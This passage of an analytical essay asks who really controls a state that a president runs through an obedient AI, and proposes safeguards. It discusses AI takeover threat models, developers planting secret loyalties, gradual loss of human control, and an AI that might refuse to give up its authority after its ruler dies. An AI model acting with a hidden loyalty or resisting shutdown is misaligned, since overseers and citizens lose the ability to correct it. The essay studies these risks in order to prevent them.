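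An AI's developers can also affect how a ruler's orders are carried out. Two presidents could give the same order to AIs from different companies and get different results because the companies trained their systems to interpret orders differently, which neither president chose. In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) argues that AI agents in a business setting move power to whoever controls their objectives and permissions. In a president's state, that could be the vendor or a few technicians in the president's own office.

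A dishonest developer could go much further and make the AI secretly loyal to the developer. The president would then be a figurehead for an AI that was intent-aligned with the developer. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a related danger, that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator. Its team's guesses at the chance of this, assuming that AI itself doesn't take over, range from 2% to 20%.

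The argument is weaker for honest developers. An engineer may have written a rule about ambiguous orders without foreseeing the roads case, and may have no way to change the rule now. That engineer has influenced the president's budget much as a schoolteacher influences the budget of a pupil who later becomes a minister. To have control, the developer would have to know roughly what its rules will lead to, or still be able to update the system.

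### An order reversed

The president sees on television that her soldiers are enforcing a curfew, decides the curfew was a mistake and cancels it. The AI withdraws the soldiers within the hour. Frederick couldn't get such prompt obedience from his officials, and it is good evidence that she is not a figurehead. People who think the AI is the real ruler can reply that she only knew about the curfew because it was on television. But they still have to accept that she controls whatever she notices, which could include most of what she cares about.

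Her success is weak evidence of how much control the developer has, since the developer may not object to ending curfews. A better test would be an order that the developer's rules forbid. If the AI refused to fire on protesters because the developer had trained it to refuse, the developer would hold a veto over part of the state. Many citizens would welcome that veto, but it would limit the president's rule, and her AI would not be fully faithful to her.

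### Reports she cannot follow

Over the years, the AI's policies become too complicated for the president to understand. Its summaries are honest, but she can't tell whether they leave out something she would have cared about. She can still reverse any order, but she doesn't know which ones to reverse.

Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar for whole governments, where people would stay sovereign in name while AI systems draft the laws, explain what they mean and advise on future ones. Human review may not help much, because the reviewers may need more AI to understand what they are reviewing.

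The president can judge some results without understanding how the AI achieves them. She can see whether her country is at war and whether the shops have food, and if she dislikes what she sees, she can demand something else. This gives her some control over those results, though it works slowly and she never learns what the alternatives were. She has lost control to the AI over results she can't observe, such as whether the courts treat similar people alike or what a pension reform will do in 30 years. Nobody decided that this should happen, and the AI did nothing disloyal. The developers haven't necessarily gained the control she lost, since they may understand the reports no better than she does.

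The ruler controls less each year, although her goals have not changed and the AI is as obedient as before. Views on which one party simply has control do not account well for this gradual loss.

### The ruler dies

Suppose the president dies in her sleep. She has named no successor, and the AI accepts orders from nobody else. The next day it governs according to its model of her intent, and makes the same decisions it would have made if she had lived but given no orders that day.

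Hardly anyone would say that the ruler is in control on Tuesday, when she is dead. But the goals are still hers, so setting them can't have been enough to put her in control on Monday either. Her death took away her ability to correct the AI. This suggests that we can roughly measure how much control she had by comparing what the state does over the ten years after her death with what it would have done if she had lived. If the two histories would have been nearly identical, she was contributing very little.

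The measure understates how much control predictable people have. A president who read every file, and whose AI foresaw each of her decisions, would seem to have controlled nothing. A better test is what would have happened if she had changed her mind in a way the AI didn't expect. While she was alive and understood the reports, she would have got her way. If she had stopped understanding them years before she died, her death may have made much less difference than it seemed to.

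A ruler's plan can plausibly keep directing events after she is gone, for as long as it covers what happens. The dead often direct the living through wills and constitutions, and Bales allows that AI systems might carry out a human plan after every human had gone, so that humanity would still, in a sense, be directing civilisation. If the president ordered that hospital care should be free, an AI that keeps it free is carrying out her decision. But when a neighbouring country collapses or a new disease appears, the AI has to guess what she would have wanted, and nobody can tell it that it has guessed wrong. Bishop Hoadly's argument about absent lawgivers then applies in full, and the AI, as the interpreter of her orders, is making the law.

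An arrangement like this could last a very long time. In the past, death limited how long anyone's values could dominate a society, because new generations replaced the old. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how people might give an AI the goal of enforcing a constitution, store copies of it in several places, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions hadn't drifted. It compares this to raising the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, who helped frame the US Constitution, and treating their answers as final.

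If an AI were built to govern by a president's opinions after her death, its builders would have to decide whether those opinions could change. If the AI kept the opinions she held when they were recorded, the country would continue to be governed by them. If it revised them as she might have done, then after 50 years the state would be following opinions that no human had ever held.

Human officials can outlast their master too. Weber says that Bismarck made his ministers completely dependent on him and was surprised to see them carry on unconcerned after he resigned. But they were then working under somebody else. If the president had named an heir, the AI would have a new principal and this would be an ordinary succession. Without an heir, her citizens live in a state that a human designed but no living human can influence, which leaves them disenfranchised in every sense that could matter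 to them.

### Which takeover would be worse

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that it could be worse for a person to take over the world with AI's help than for an AI to take over alone. Developers train models to be kind and honest, whereas evolution often rewarded people for selfishness. If an AI seized power, its training would have gone wrong, and its values might be strange. But a person who seized power would probably be unusually ruthless and might be vengeful or sadistic, which an AI seems less likely to be. Davidson is less sure about future systems, because their training may consist largely of automated tasks that reward getting results.

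He also thinks it very important that an AI capable of taking over would avoid some disastrous mistakes that a human ruler might make, but he adds that a human who followed AI advice could do equally well. This removes one difference between human rule and AI rule. If the president takes advice only about means, the state combines her cruelty with the AI's competence, which may be the worst result available. If she also takes its advice about ends, its kindness might restrain her. Her character would then affect fewer decisions and matter less, and her rule would start to look like rule by a well-behaved AI.

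A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* suggested comparing worlds where people only just solved alignment with worlds where they only just failed, to the extent that this division makes sense. The president's state counts as a success by that standard because her AI does what she means. But if the AI effectively rules, there is also a good case for counting the state among the AI-controlled worlds. Davidson needs a way to classify such cases before concluding which kind of takeover people should fear more.

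The two dangers may also occur together. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who seizes power through AI has to trust it to carry out the seizure, and can't easily use other people to control it. If the system turned out to be misaligned, the coup would already have brought it most of the way to taking power itself.

### When nobody is steering

All four views assume that somebody is in control. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose their influence without a coup or any disloyal AI. In their account, states have served their citizens partly because they needed them to pay taxes, work, fight and staff the government. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. Even totalitarian states have needed human police, who can refuse an order. A state run by AI may need none of these people, so the president's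 citizens have lost a protection that the subjects of earlier dictators still had.

Competition also puts pressure on the president. If a neighbouring state lets its AI act without waiting for approval, it may grow and arm faster than hers. She might sincerely want to read every important plan but find that the delay puts her country at too great a disadvantage. If both rulers want only to be secure, and each has an AI that faithfully builds enough weapons to match the other side, the result is an arms race that no ruler, AI or developer chose.

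Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough, because societies can drift away from what people want while each system does what it was told. Rulers have always had to respond to their rivals, and they can still have some control under that pressure. But an exhausted population could once force its rulers to stop by refusing to fight or work, and a population that the state doesn't need has much less power to do that.

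### Blame and prevention

Suppose the AI imprisons an innocent man on a reasonable reading of one of the president's orders, and she never hears of it. The views suggest different answers about who is to blame and what people should have done beforehand.

| Who controls the state | Who answers for the imprisonment | What prevention has to stop |
|---|---|---|
| The president | She does, whether or not she read the file | One person commanding the AI alone |
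| The AI | Whoever gave it the power, if a machine can't be held to account | Handing over the decisions, even to a loyal system |
| Both, by domain | She does for the order, and whoever gave the AI its powers does for how it used them | Handing over the domains that matter most |
| The developers | They do, if they could have foreseen it or still had the power to correct it | Secret loyalties and private control over updates |

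The president should not escape blame for unpopular arrests by claiming that the AI is the one ruling. As Nyholm noted, people can be responsible for things they don't directly control, and she chose to give the system these powers and to remove everyone who could have checked it. She is therefore responsible for the kinds of harm she could have expected, even if she controlled none of the individual cases. It is harder to blame her for what the AI does 50 years after her death. By then, more of the responsibility would lie with anyone who could have shut it down and didn't.

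Many precautions against this kind of rule work regardless of who would be in control, so people can adopt them without settling that question. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) recommends that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several parties. It also recommends that governments buy AI for critical purposes from more than one independent provider. Having several providers would make it harder for one person to command the whole state through a single system, and would give an honest president rival experts to consult, as Weber's kings had.

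An AI that always accepts correction from its principal is less likely to seize power for itself, but it is also ideal for a dictator. Developers could train it to refuse to help with a coup, as some soldiers would, but it would have to keep refusing even if the president ordered it to stop. The developers, or whoever wrote the rules for them, would then hold some of the power denied to the president. Citizens would have reason to want a legislature to make those rules in public and remain able to change them.

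In the dead ruler's case, a simpler precaution would be a law that made the AI's authority expire every year unless an elected body renewed it. An independent means of enforcing the law would have to be in place beforehand, because an AI loyal to a president who had wanted to rule forever might refuse to give up its authority.
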